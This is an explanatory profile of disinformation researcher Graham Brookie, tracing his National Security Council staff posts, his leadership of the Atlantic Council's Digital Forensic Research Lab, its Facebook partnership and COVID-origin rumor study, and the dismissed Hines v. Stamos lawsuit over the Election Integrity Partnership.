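# Graham Brookie: From the Obama White House to the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab

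## Who is Graham Brookie, and what did he do in the Obama White House?

Graham Brookie is an American specialist in disinformation and technology policy who served on the National Security Council staff under President Barack Obama. He is now vice president for technology programs and strategy at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and senior director of its Digital Forensic Research Lab, or DFRLab.

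The Atlantic Council was founded in 1961 to keep North America and Western Europe working together after the Second World War. Its staff now cover international affairs much more widely. The Council describes itself as nonpartisan and takes money from foundations, companies, individuals and governments. It also publishes much of the public information about Brookie's career, so the account below relies heavily on what his employer says about him.

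The DFRLab studies disinformation, which is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is false material that people pass on in good faith. *Durango High School graduate leads laboratory exposing misinformation*, a profile from around the 2020 election in Brookie's hometown newspaper, the Durango Herald, gives the example of a well-meaning aunt who reposts wild claims. Because the difference is intent, the same post can be disinformation when its author publishes it and misinformation when the aunt shares it. The lab does open-source research, which means that its investigators work from evidence anyone can look up, such as social media posts, satellite images and public records. Brookie came to this work from government jobs in which much of the material was secret.

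### Education

Brookie comes from Durango, Colorado, and finished high school there in 2008. The Durango Herald reports that he began his career in public service before he left school, and that he interned for Colorado senators Ken Salazar and Michael Bennet. Only the internship with Salazar could have started before he graduated, because Bennet took over Salazar's Senate seat in January 2009.

According to DFRLab's *Graham Brookie*, the lab's current official biography, he graduated cum laude "with degrees" from American University in Washington. The biography doesn't name the subjects, but the Herald reports that he earned two degrees in political science. It is unclear whether these were two bachelor's degrees or a bachelor's and a master's, and no source gives a graduation date. A student who left school in 2008 and took four years to complete a first degree would have finished in 2012,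 which is consistent with the Herald's report that he started at the White House that year.

The biography also lists the London School of Economics' "general course". LSE's *About the General Course* describes this as a study-abroad program, rather than a separate qualification, in which students from overseas universities spend a full academic year in London. LSE's 2026–27 brochure asks applicants for at least two years of earlier university study. Students take four year-long undergraduate courses, or the equivalent in half-units, in the same lectures and classes as LSE's own students, and the year usually counts toward their degree at home. If similar rules applied in Brookie's time, he went to London in the autumn of 2010 at the earliest, as part of his American degree.

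### The National Security Council staff

The Herald reports that Brookie worked in the White House from 2012 to 2017. According to a photo caption in the same article, he was working for the National Security Council when he met Obama in 2016. These are the only dates for his government service, as the official biographies list his posts without dates.

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president on how domestic, foreign and military policy should fit together. The council consists of the president, the vice president and a few cabinet secretaries. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) notes that people also use "NSC" for the staff that supports the council. Brookie joined this staff, which includes permanent employees of the president's office and officials on loan from government departments. According to the Belfer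 Center, a research center at Harvard, senior staffers tend to be political appointees, while junior ones are mostly career officials on loan. Brookie was a few years out of high school and had no known career in a department, so he fits neither description neatly. No source gives his rank or the terms on which the White House hired him.

Brookie's posts on the National Security Council staff included work in the directorates for East Asia and for the Middle East and North Africa. Each directorate is an office that follows one region or subject. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2010) describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, set up similar regional and topical offices in the late 1970s. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the staff's ordinary work includes supplying expertise on the issues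 before the council, drafting memos and speeches, and handling questions from Congress.

NSC staff also run meetings. According to the Congressional Research Service, a staff member who covers a region or topic usually chairs an interagency committee, at about the assistant secretary level, that handles the matter day to day. The next level up is a committee of deputy department heads, followed by a committee of department heads. The president makes the final decision. Brookie's role in this system during his time in the directorates is unknown. He may have drafted papers for such meetings, arranged the meetings, or done something else.

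The order of his posts is partly a guess. The biographies identify his last job and the one before it, then add that he "also" worked in the directorates. Those posts presumably came first, when he was most junior.

### Adviser to the homeland security adviser

Brookie's longest role in government, according to the DFRLab, was as adviser to the assistant to the president for homeland security and counterterrorism. That official was commonly known as the homeland security adviser, and "assistant to the president" is one of the highest ranks on the White House staff.

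In May 2009, the office took the form in which Brookie knew it. Until then, separate White House staffs had handled national security and homeland security. In *Statement on the White House Organization for Homeland Security and Counterterrorism*, Obama (2009) called this an "artificial divide" and merged the two into a single National Security Staff under the national security adviser. He kept the Homeland Security Council as the place where departments would deliberate on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, natural disasters and pandemic influenza. He also announced new directorates and positions for areas such as cybersecurity, border security and disaster recovery.

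The merger could have reduced the homeland security adviser to one of the national security adviser's deputies. Obama guarded against that by retaining the post as his principal White House adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism, with "direct and immediate access" to him. The adviser could go straight to the president but relied on a staff that another official directed.

John Brennan held the office under Obama until March 2013, when he left to run the CIA. Lisa Monaco, a former federal prosecutor, took over on March 8, according to SNAC's archival database entry *Monaco, Lisa, 1968-*. Lawfare's *Lisa Monaco* confirms that she stayed until 2017. She advised the president on counterterrorism, chaired the cabinet-level committee on homeland security and coordinated the government's response to crises such as terrorist attacks, cyber incidents and natural disasters.

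Brookie worked directly for Monaco, across the hall from the Situation Room, the secure complex where White House officials follow crises, according to The Durango Herald. His official biographies don't name his superior. His first months in the White House probably overlapped with Brennan's last, but nothing connects the two men. If Monaco was the only holder of her post he worked for, his job began in March 2013 or later.

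Brookie spent at most five years in the White House, between some point in 2012 and January 2017. If he held only the four posts in his biography, one after another, his "longest role" must have lasted about a year or more. It must have been shorter than Monaco's tenure of just under four years, because he moved to another post before the administration ended.

The best evidence of what Brookie did for Monaco is his own short description in the Herald interview. "We worked around the clock on top secret systems," he told the paper, which gives as examples the campaign against ISIS, policy on hostages in the Middle East, and cybersecurity. This is good evidence of what the office worked on, but rather weak evidence of Brookie's part in it. Monaco had access to the president and chaired a cabinet-level committee. The secretaries on that committee ran departments, and Obama could overrule all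 of them. An aide to Monaco had none of these powers. Brookie might still have had influence through the information he gave her and his advice on how to use it, but no source ties him to a particular decision.

Such jobs may have been more than clerical. The Congressional Research Service records a long-running complaint that the NSC staff had grown too large, from about 50 people in the early 1990s to between 300 and 400, and that it micromanaged the departments, "often by relatively junior personnel". Others blame the growth on poor coordination among the departments, which pushed work up to the White House. On either view, fairly young staffers could influence officials who outranked them. But the debate was about the staff as a whole and did not address Brookie specifically.

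The official biographies also slightly overstate the homeland security adviser's role, describing the adviser as the president's top aide for "cybersecurity, counterterrorism, intelligence, and homeland security issues". Counterterrorism and homeland security match Obama's statement, and cybersecurity fits the account of Monaco's duties. Intelligence is more doubtful, since federal law makes the director of national intelligence the president's principal adviser on intelligence matters. The description is accurate only if "aide" means someone on the White House staff.

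### Strategic communications

Brookie's last government post was as an adviser for strategic communications, a term the Obama administration used for more than press work. The White House's *National Framework for Strategic Communication* (2010), a report Congress had required by law, described such communication as essential to the country's legitimacy abroad and to its policy aims, and made matching actions to words a responsibility shared across government. For example, a speech about civilian casualties would do little good if military practice contradicted it.

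Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, was the senior official in this field. He oversaw the president's national security communications, speechwriting and global engagement, according to the White House's *Ben Rhodes*. None of the biographies names Brookie's superior in this job, but it would be natural for an adviser on strategic communications to work under Rhodes.

They give the post three parts. Digital strategy would cover how the White House used websites and social media, and audience engagement would mean reaching particular groups of people and hearing back from them. The third part is "coordinating a cohesive record" of Obama's national security and foreign policy. This could mean that Brookie helped to assemble documents for the archives as the administration drew to a close, or that he helped to shape a public account of what Obama had achieved, which is more political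 work. No source explains the phrase.

This post has the clearest link to his later career because it dealt with how governments reach the public online, though none of the descriptions of it mention disinformation.

### The biographies as evidence

At least six versions of Brookie's biography are in circulation, but they are much closer to one source than to six. Their agreement about his White House years mostly shows that editors copied one text. The biography on the DFRLab's website also appears, word for word, in the Atlantic Council's *Graham Brookie*. SXSW's *Graham Brookie*, a 2019 speaker page for the festival in Texas, has nearly the same sentences about his government jobs, and the organizers state there that participants supply the descriptions. Just Security's *Graham Brookie*, an author page on a national security law site, repeats those sentences.

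The differences between versions of his biography are more informative. The earliest is the press release in which the Atlantic Council announced Brookie's appointment as director of the lab, which he had joined in May 2017 as managing editor. It lists the same government posts but omits his education, and it describes the communications job only as digital strategy and audience engagement. The reference to a "cohesive record" of Obama's foreign policy appears in the SXSW version and has stayed in the official text since. The statement that his job with the homeland security adviser was his longest is newer still and appears only in the current official text. The SXSW and Just Security pages state only that he served there "previously". A shorter biography, Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie*, lists the posts without giving their order.

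None of this suggests that the biographies are false. Every version lists the same posts, and such additions are to be expected when people revise a résumé over the years. The Herald also confirms the most important job and names the official he served, though its reporter relied at least partly on Brookie. But only texts that he or his employer probably wrote support the "longest role" and the "cohesive record", so these claims deserve less confidence than the list of jobs.

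All six versions of the biography omit the dates of his government posts, his rank, the names of his superiors and any example of a memo, meeting or policy he worked on. Some of these omissions are normal for a short biography, and others reflect how the NSC staff works. The Congressional Research Service notes that most national security posts in the White House do not need Senate approval. NSC staff also do not routinely testify before Congress. A person can therefore spend five years there and leave very little on the public record, especially in a junior job where much of the work is classified.

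## How did the DFRLab grow under his direction?

Brookie did not start the lab, though at least one news report credits him with it. The work behind it began by 2015, when Russia was denying that its troops were fighting in eastern Ukraine. *Hiding in plain sight* (Czuperski, Herbst and colleagues, 2015), an Atlantic Council report, used public evidence to show that Russian troops were fighting there. Sen (2015) writes in *Mr. Putin’s Lies Hiding in Plain Sight* that the report tracked soldiers and equipment across the border through social media posts. Some of the evidence came from soldiers' selfies, which carried location data.

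The Council set up the DFRLab in 2016. The DFRLab says its first purpose was to analyze disinformation about the invasion and prove from open sources that Russian forces were there. DFRLab's *Putin's Undeclared War* (2016) calls the earlier report the lab's "first full length report", although that report came out the year before the lab existed.

The claim that Brookie founded the lab comes from a Reuters article, Menn (2018), *U.S. think tank's tiny lab helps Facebook battle fake social media*, which names Ben Nimmo, a former journalist and NATO spokesman, as co-founder. Brookie is very unlikely to have been a founder, because Menn dates the lab's creation to 2016 and places him at the National Security Council for the last four years of the Obama administration, which ended in January 2017. Maks Czuperski, the first-named author of the 2015 report, is a more likely founder. The Atlantic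 Council was calling him the lab's director by February 2017.

When the Council later promoted Brookie, it described the lab as known for its work on Ukraine, Syria and elections. The lab had worked on all three subjects before he arrived. It published a report on Russia's Syrian campaign in April 2016 and *Breaking Aleppo*, on the last months of the battle for that city, in February 2017. The lab's investigators used geolocation, working out where someone took a picture or video from details visible in it. In April 2017, the month before Brookie arrived, Maks Czuperski and Nimmo published an article on who was spreading Russian state media in French before France's presidential election.

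### From managing editor to director

Brookie joined the lab as managing editor in May 2017. By May 2018 he was also its acting director, according to Mother Jones' *Facebook is Enlisting These Disinformation Detection Pros to Fight Fake News* (2018). The Atlantic Council announced his permanent appointment on June 22, 2018, the first day of 360/OS, the lab's two-day summit in Berlin, where journalists, activists and technology specialists took part in workshops and live investigations.

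The announcement does not mention a predecessor. Brookie almost certainly replaced Czuperski, since the lab lists Czuperski as a former director, but it is unclear when or why he left.

According to Brookie's current DFRLab biography, the Council named him director "when it was launched as a center". He was not the first director, though that wording could easily suggest he was. The Council may have raised the lab's formal status in 2018, but the press release on his appointment does not mention such a change, and the Council was already calling the lab a "center" in early 2017.

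He took over a small operation. When Menn visited in August 2018, the lab's head office was a room twelve feet square with no nameplate on the door. The Washington staff of four, which doesn't include anyone who worked in other cities, sat around three desks pushed together.

### Facebook's money and the lab's independence

The lab was already much better known than its office suggested, partly because of an agreement with Facebook on May 17, 2018, five weeks before Brookie's appointment. Facebook was being heavily criticized for letting Russian propaganda spread before the 2016 US election and wanted outside help.

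The lab described the partnership as more distant than Facebook did. In *Announcing New Election Partnership With the Atlantic Council* (2018), Facebook expected the lab's experts to work closely with its security, policy and product teams and supply "real-time insights" on new disinformation campaigns. In *Why We’re Partnering With Facebook on Election Integrity* (2018), a post that Mother Jones attributes to Brookie, the lab promised to watch all platforms critically, "including Facebook itself", and added, "We will not be monitoring elections for Facebook." Both descriptions could be true, but a group that briefs a company's product teams is closer to a contractor than the lab's version implies.

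Early in the partnership, in the summer of 2018, Facebook took down 32 pages and accounts whose owners were posing as leftists and minority activists in the United States. Menn reports that the day before Facebook announced the takedown, it gave the lab exclusive access to some of the pages. The lab's researchers compared them with fake Russian pages from 2016 and pointed out the similarities at Facebook's news conference. Facebook declined to say who was responsible.

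This division of labor suited Facebook. Alex Stamos, then its chief security officer, argued that such companies lack the information to link a campaign to a government's political goals. Menn adds that accusing a government is awkward for a company that wants to do business in that country.

Facebook had concluded from internal data that the accounts were fake. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* acknowledges that the lab's researchers had no access to that data, so they could study what the pages had posted but had to trust Facebook's conclusion.

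Facebook also gave the lab an undisclosed amount of money, which Brookie told Reuters was enough to put the company at the top of the Atlantic Council's donor list, alongside the British government. Critics objected mainly to this funding. Miranda Bogen, a policy analyst at the research group Upturn, told Mother Jones that some might ask whether organizations that "rely on a friendly relationship with Facebook" could stay neutral when their conclusions threatened their access. Her concern would apply even without the donation, because the lab also depended on Facebook to see suspicious accounts early.

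Other critics were more concerned about government funding. The Libertarian Institute's *Media Ignore Government Influence on Facebook’s Plan to Fight Government Influence* (2018) argued that the Council is a poor judge of foreign propaganda because it takes money from the US State Department and the US Navy. The lab has also scrutinized Americans, however. It exposed disinformation by the American far right before the 2017 French election, and its later work on COVID-19 criticized President Trump and other US politicians.

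The lab had two main answers. First, under its donor policy, the Council accepts gifts only on condition that it keeps its intellectual independence. Second, the lab uses open-source methods and publishes its evidence so that anyone with internet access can check it rather than take the lab's credibility for granted. Brookie told Mother Jones that the research community was "for good reason, highly skeptical".

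The second answer is stronger, but it covers only what the lab publishes, which readers can test. A donor's influence would be hardest to detect in investigations the lab decided not to begin, because readers can't see them. However, none of these critics gives an example of Facebook or any other donor changing a finding.

The lab's total budget is unclear, so it is hard to say how much it relied on any one donor. The only exact figure for a grant is in Civic Tech Field Guide (2021), a directory of technology projects, which lists $45,000 from the philanthropic organization Luminate in 2020.

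### Training and policy

Early in 2019 Brookie made two hires that widened the lab's work beyond its own investigations. On February 28 the Atlantic Council announced that Andy Carvin, a digital journalist, was joining as a senior fellow. It said he would oversee training and create standards for open-source investigations, and advise the growing international team of investigators the lab calls "Digital Sherlocks".

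Before Brookie became director, the lab had already held a 360/OS summit in 2017 and was trying to spread its methods among journalists and civil society groups. Carvin's appointment put a senior person in charge of this work. The training has since become a regular Digital Sherlocks program, and the lab now describes training others as one of its main activities.

The second hire, on March 8, was Emerson Brooking, an author and defense analyst. The Atlantic Council (2019) hired him to apply the lab's research to policy, and he is now the lab's director of strategy. According to the Atlantic Council, he took leave in 2022 and 2023 to advise the US Defense Department on cyber policy and helped write its 2023 cyber strategy. That experience is useful for policy work, but it also brings the lab closer to the US government, whose influence already worries the lab's critics.

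The lab later named its policy work the Democracy + Tech Initiative. DFRLab's *Atlantic Council’s Digital Forensic Research Lab Launches Democracy + Tech Initiative* (2021), dated June 17, 2021, presents the initiative as new. A garbled sentence in Brookie's biography appears to date the launch to 2019. The most likely explanation is that the biography means the start of the lab's policy work, around the time Brooking arrived. The initiative aims to promote technology, and rules for it, that respect human rights and support open societies, a much broader subject than disinformation.

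### How an investigation works: *Weaponized*

Research remained the core of the lab's work. In 2020 the lab took part in the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition that tracked false claims about voting in the US election. It also worked with the Associated Press for nine months on a study of rumors that COVID-19 was a bioweapon or had escaped from a laboratory. *Weaponized* (Bandeira, Aleksejeva and colleagues, 2021) covered China, the United States, Russia and Iran during the first six months of the outbreak.

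Brookie was one of four editors of the study by Bandeira and colleagues. The report credits four other people with the research and writing, but the study's web page lists all eight as authors.

The researchers first searched for words such as "coronavirus" and "bioweapon". They then added phrases that turned up in the results, such as "Wuhan pneumonia" and "military games", and searched again. The searches returned millions of posts and articles, mainly in English, Mandarin, Russian and Farsi. The team chose 311 of these for a database, favoring those that were early, had drawn a lot of engagement, or showed a rumor reaching a new country or platform. Researchers checked each item by hand to identify its country of origin.

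Most of the items fell into four groups:

- The US Army brought the virus to Wuhan during the Military World Games, an international sports event in October 2019.
- The virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan.
- The United States released the virus to weaken China's economy.
- The United States engineered the virus to attack particular ethnic groups.

The team used hypergeometric analysis to find out which stories were typical of each country. This compares how often a word occurs in one country's items with how often it would occur there by chance. Suppose that 30 of the 311 items contained the word "leak" and that 100 of the 311 were American (these numbers are invented). If the word were unrelated to country, about 10 of the items containing it (30 × 100/311) would be American. The probability that exactly k of them would be American by chance is C(30, k) × C(281, 100 − k) / C(311, 100),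 where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 25 this probability is tiny, so "leak" would count as typical of the United States.

In the real data, "leak", "lab" and "Wuhan" stood out in American items. Chinese items centered on the Military World Games and Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland. Russian items often mentioned Ukraine and Georgia, where Russian media had long spread rumors about US-funded laboratories.

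The 311 items were not a random sample. The researchers selected them, so they are good for tracing how a rumor traveled but poor for measuring how common it was. The researchers used larger collections to measure that, sometimes with less dramatic results. For example, between January 1 and April 17, 2020, the bioweapon story appeared in only 2.5 percent of Russian-language online news articles that mentioned the virus.

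The team also checked the people behind the claims. Igor Nikulin, who appeared on Russian television at least 18 times early in the pandemic, suggested that the United States had made the virus. Russian state media introduced him as a former member of a United Nations council on biological and chemical weapons. Election records confirmed his biography's account that he had run for office four times and lost, but the researchers found that no such council exists, and UN officials whom the Associated Press contacted did not recognize his name.

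The most careful part of the study concerns Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman. On March 12 and 13, 2020, Zhao suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. By February 2021, these tweets had nearly 47,000 retweets and quote tweets. To find out whether fake accounts had driven the sharing, the lab looked for accounts that had engaged with many of his posts. It found 137 that had interacted with at least eight of 11 tweets, and 26 of these had since changed their names or disappeared. The researchers checked the remaining 111 by hand. Some had been silent for months before they shared Zhao's posts, and others had never tweeted before.

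The 137 accounts produced only 1.28 percent of the interactions, and there was little evidence of who ran them. Bandeira and colleagues concluded that there had been some disjointed attempts at fake amplification, but that most of the activity in the network they mapped came openly from Chinese diplomats, state media and their staff. The researchers had looked for a conspiracy and reported that they had mostly not found one, which is a good example of the lab's method working as it should.

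They reached a similar general conclusion, that no single government controlled the bioweapon story. Russia, China and Iran mostly picked up rumors that were already spreading, which is easier than inventing new ones, and they were less coordinated than the researchers had expected. The Associated Press, in a report that VOA also published, put more emphasis on Beijing, saying that China rather than Russia "took the lead" in spreading foreign disinformation about the virus's origins. The two accounts are compatible. A Russian army outlet was the first state-backed source to suggest that the virus was American, on January 20, 2020, but its article had only 31 Facebook engagements by April.

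The study is weaker when it judges the rumors themselves. It calls the claim that China built a bioweapon false, and the idea of a laboratory accident "unverified and increasingly unlikely". The second judgment was based partly on experts from the World Health Organization, who had spoken only days before publication, after a visit to Wuhan. That judgment looks less sound now, because US intelligence agencies later disagreed about whether the pandemic began with an accident.

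### How large is the lab now?

Brookie's current biography credits him with turning a start-up into "a global leader" and says the lab has a staff of more than three dozen people in seventeen countries. Another version says it has "more than 50 experts" on six continents. The two figures may count different groups, so the gap between them doesn't show that the lab lost people. "Experts" can include outside fellows, such as the investigator Eliot Higgins, who was a nonresident senior fellow in 2017, while "staff" normally means employees. Neither figure is directly comparable with the four people Menn met in 2018, who were only the Washington office. The lab has clearly grown a great deal, but the exact rate is uncertain.

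According to the biography, the lab has "connected and empowered" more than 4,000 "emerging experts" in over 150 countries through its training and related work. They do not work for the lab, and it is unclear from the wording whether all of them completed a course or some only attended an event. The Atlantic Council also credits the lab with more than 1,000 investigations since 2016, including some from before Brookie led it.

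Since 2025 the US government has cut much of its support for this field. In April of that year the National Science Foundation ended grants for research on combating misinformation and disinformation, and the closure of the US foreign aid agency reduced funding for digital rights groups abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Cuts Starve Internet Watchdogs That Fight Disinformation* describes the effects on groups that monitor extremists online. There is no direct evidence that the DFRLab lost staff or dropped projects as a result. It was still publishing investigations in the spring of 2026, reporting on a foreign influence operation disguised as a Polish news site and on how the successor to a Czech branch of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was evading sanctions.

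## Why was he sued over work on the 2020 election, and what came of it?

In May 2023, two social media users sued Brookie, his employer and several other researchers over the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition the DFRLab had joined to track false claims about voting in the 2020 US election. They alleged that the partnership had helped the government censor Americans. A federal judge dismissed the case on July 1, 2026, and on November 24 an appeals court upheld the part of his decision that it reviewed. The plaintiffs lost because they could not show that the partnership had caused Facebook or Twitter to restrict them. Neither court ruled on whether the defendants had broken the law.

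### How the partnership worked

*The Long Fuse*, the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, dates the partnership's official start to July 26, 2020, 100 days before the election. The DFRLab's partners were the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, and Graphika, a social media analysis firm. About 120 people across the four groups worked on the project, according to the University of Washington's *UW Center for an Informed Public co-authors report on mis- and disinformation* (2021).

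In a passage of its final report that the Social Science Research Council (2021) quotes, the partnership justified the project by arguing that no federal agency focused on, or had authority over, election misinformation that began inside the United States. This left a "critical gap" for private groups to fill. Much of the later dispute is about why the gap existed. If Congress had simply never assigned the job, it was natural for universities and think tanks to take it on. But if the government lacked the authority because the Constitution protects such speech, a private group that filled the gap at the government's request might be helping it do something forbidden.

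CISA, the federal agency that helps protect elections, had "limited capabilities" to track disinformation, according to early planning notes that the government released and the conservative watchdog Judicial Watch (2023) published. So the plan was for Stanford to coordinate the work, together with Graphika, the DFRLab and a team at the University of Washington. The planners feared, for example, that Russia might change few votes or none, claim to have changed many more, and set off a panic about the result. In practice, a lot of the work concerned rumors among Americans, such as stories about ballots in dumpsters and votes cast in the names of dead people.

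According to *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026), analysts logged each rumor as a "ticket", a case file in the project-management program Jira. They found some rumors themselves and received others as tips, which both the Democratic and Republican national committees were free to send. Renée DiResta, who was research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, was also a defendant in the lawsuit and has an obvious interest in how this procedure looks.

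If a county election official reported a post claiming that ballots marked in felt-tip pen would not count, an analyst would open a ticket and check whether the post fell within the project's scope. That scope covered voting procedures and attempts to discredit the election in advance, so a post about face masks would not qualify. If the felt-tip post also appeared to significantly breach Facebook's election rules, the partnership might share the ticket with Facebook, which would decide whether to remove the post, label it or leave it alone.

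According to notes that Judicial Watch published, the planners intended to handle tips differently depending on who sent them. Election officials were to get a quick and open answer, but with political groups the team had to be "extremely careful" and disclose only what it meant to make public.

By DiResta's count, the platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time, and when they did act, they mostly added a label. She writes that the few posts they took down were almost all threats of violence, phishing or fake official accounts. The appeals court's ruling supports her main point, finding that in most instances the platforms took "no detectable action", as quoted in Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026). But the judges also found that participants sometimes recommended actions to the platforms, which goes further than the ticket sharing DiResta describes.

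After the election, according to DiResta, the researchers counted 22 million tweets that had spread the year's most viral election rumors. The figure measures how far the rumors traveled, not how many posts anyone reported to Twitter. But DiResta writes that Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official, started a blog in late 2022 and claimed that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. America First Legal, the conservative group that brought the lawsuit, cited Benz's theories in the suit and announced that the partnership had "tracked 22 million posts" as misinformation on Twitter.

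It is hard to say how much of this the DFRLab did. Stanford coordinated the project. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, later listed only Stanford and the University of Washington as the project's leaders.

### The email about CISA

Brookie's most awkward contribution to the dispute is a sentence in an email that Fox News dates to July 31, 2020, five days after the partnership's official launch. He wrote that "we" had just set up an election partnership "at the request of DHS/CISA" (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent) and were in weekly contact about disinformation. The House Judiciary Committee, then under Republican control, included the email in a 103-page staff report on the partnership, published on November 6, 2023. The Maine Wire quotes the end of Brookie's sentence slightly differently, but both versions mention the weekly contact.

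The committee's majority made the phrase part of a broader accusation in a March 2024 letter from its chairman, Jim Jordan, to CISA's director (House Judiciary Committee, 2024). Jordan argued that CISA had prompted Stanford and others to create the partnership, which then sent the platforms thousands of links with recommendations on how to censor them. He wrote that the flagged posts included true information, jokes and political opinions. In his view, CISA had used "proxies and partners" to do what it could not lawfully do itself.

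The first step of this argument is fairly strong. Brookie ran one of the four member groups, and he wrote the email within days of the launch, years before anyone had a reason to argue about the wording. The planning notes fit his account, since they begin with what CISA couldn't do. But "request" could mean several things. InfluenceWatch reports that the idea came from four Stanford students who were interning at CISA. If so, people with ties to both Stanford and CISA may have suggested a project that both then welcomed, and Brookie may have heard about it secondhand. He didn't say in the email who at CISA made the request.

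Asking researchers to study election rumors is very different from choosing which posts they should report, or from threatening a company that leaves a post up. An email from the project's first week can't show that CISA did either over the next three months.

The other evidence about the government's role is mixed. The planning notes record that CISA had privacy concerns and should stay out of discussions about "U.S. persons". Officials may have been trying to respect a legal limit, or arranging for others to cross it on their behalf. The notes also describe email lists as "bad" because of public records requirements. That is harder to explain innocently, because it suggests that someone preferred the public not to see the correspondence. Judicial Watch also describes messages from the ticket system that reached CISA recipients in October 2020, so CISA was not entirely cut off from the tickets.

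The State Department was also involved through its Global Engagement Center, an office that dealt with foreign propaganda. The office contacted researchers in the partnership on October 14, 2020, on CISA's recommendation. The Washington Examiner's *DHS recommended State Department contact 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* reports that the office submitted tickets and that one of its employees later thanked the team for letting him take part as an analyst. Stanford has argued that the office's role was minor.

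So the government was closer to the project than the phrase "academic research" implies, but none of these documents contains a government demand that a platform remove a post. The committee's theory also has a political difficulty, because CISA and the State Department were both part of the Trump administration in 2020. Officials can work against the president they serve under, but the theory needs evidence that they did.

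The Election Integrity Partnership was open about working with officials, and wrote in its final report that it had "bridged the gap between government and civil society". Its members deny that this amounted to censorship. Kate Starbird, who led the University of Washington team, told the Washington Examiner that the partnership "did not 'suppress domestic speech'" and that its researchers had worked to identify false claims that could keep people from voting or weaken trust in the results. She also said her team was not in touch with CISA in the fall of 2020. That doesn't contradict Brookie's email, which was about the summer and came from a different member group. CISA declined to comment for the same article. Brookie does not appear to have explained the email publicly.

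### *Hines v. Stamos*

America First Legal filed the lawsuit in a federal court in Louisiana on May 2, 2023, six months before the committee published its report. Stephen Miller, a longtime adviser to Donald Trump, founded the organization. One plaintiff, Jill Hines, co-directs Health Freedom Louisiana, a group that campaigned against mask and vaccine mandates. The other, Jim Hoft, owns The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing news site. They hoped to represent everyone in a similar position.

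*Hines v. Stamos*, a 2024 appeals court opinion on FindLaw, lists Brookie and the Atlantic Council among the defendants. The others included Stanford, Graphika, DiResta, Starbird and Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who had gone on to direct the Stanford Internet Observatory. The plaintiffs later added the Aspen Institute, another think tank. According to The Federalist, a conservative magazine, the complaint accused Brookie of playing a "leading role in the censorship activities".

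The lawsuit also covered the Virality Project, in which the same four groups studied rumors about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. America First Legal called the two projects "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history".

The plaintiffs made five claims: conspiracy to violate civil rights, deprivation of rights under color of state law, violation of the First Amendment, interference with their contracts and business relationships, and breach of duty. They wanted damages and a court order against the defendants. The First Amendment restricts the government, and most of the defendants were private, so the plaintiffs alleged that the researchers had worked with officials to pressure the platforms.

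The case first went to Judge Terry Doughty, who was already hearing *Murthy v. Missouri*, a related suit in which Hines, Hoft and others had sued federal officials directly. On July 4, 2023, Doughty barred much of the government from contacting social media companies about their users' posts. He wrote that, if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". The Supreme Court overturned the order in June 2024 because none of the plaintiffs had standing (the legal right to bring a claim) to seek it.

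The early rulings in the suit against the researchers were about procedure. The defendants asked Doughty to send the dispute to private arbitration, which Facebook's and Twitter's terms of service require for many users' complaints. He refused because the defendants were not parties to those terms. They appealed, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Louisiana, threw out his refusal without deciding whether the dispute belonged in arbitration. It told him that he first had to settle whether he had jurisdiction over the defendants, none of whom had agreed to arbitrate in Louisiana and all of whom objected to being sued there.

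In December 2024, Doughty declined to dismiss the case on that ground and let the plaintiffs collect evidence about the defendants' connections to Louisiana. America First Legal called this a "VICTORY" and predicted that the documents would establish "active steps to censor citizens in Louisiana". The ruling was a limited win for the plaintiffs, since it let them look for evidence but did not mean that they had any.

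### Why the case failed

To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a court could remedy. The case failed because the evidence did not show that the injuries Hines and Hoft claimed were traceable to the defendants' conduct.

Hines's best argument was about timing. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 web pages and posts, including one in which Hines urged her followers to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 public health emergency. The next day, Facebook removed a post from her page and reduced the page's reach. Hines inferred that someone in the partnership had drawn Facebook's attention to her.

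The details don't support this. Facebook left up the post that the Democrats had sent and removed a different one, which included an article called "Masks Don't Work". The partnership marked her COVID-19 posts as out of scope in its own records, and nobody found a message to Facebook about her. Facebook had also been policing claims about the virus since early in the pandemic, labeling about 50 million items in April 2020 alone, so it had little need for a tip to notice her page. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) quotes Doughty's conclusion that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar".

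Hoft's claim was a better test of the plaintiffs' theory, because the partnership had reported some material from his site, The Gateway Pundit. DiResta writes that 19 tickets contained the site's content and that the partnership sent some of them to platforms. The platforms sometimes decided that the material broke no rules. In one case, Facebook had labeled a post hours before the partnership flagged it. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, months after the election project had stopped monitoring rumors, and the plaintiffs found nothing connecting the suspension to the project's work.

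Doughty dismissed the whole case on July 1, 2026, because the plaintiffs lacked standing and his court had no jurisdiction over the defendants. DiResta presents this as proof that the censorship theory was false. The ruling is strong evidence against these two plaintiffs' version of it, particularly because Doughty had been so receptive to the theory three years earlier. He also agreed with the defendants that the evidence gave no factual basis for concluding that either project had coerced a platform to censor the plaintiffs. But he never ruled on the merits of the five claims, and he dismissed the case "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs could in principle sue again, though they would need much better evidence.

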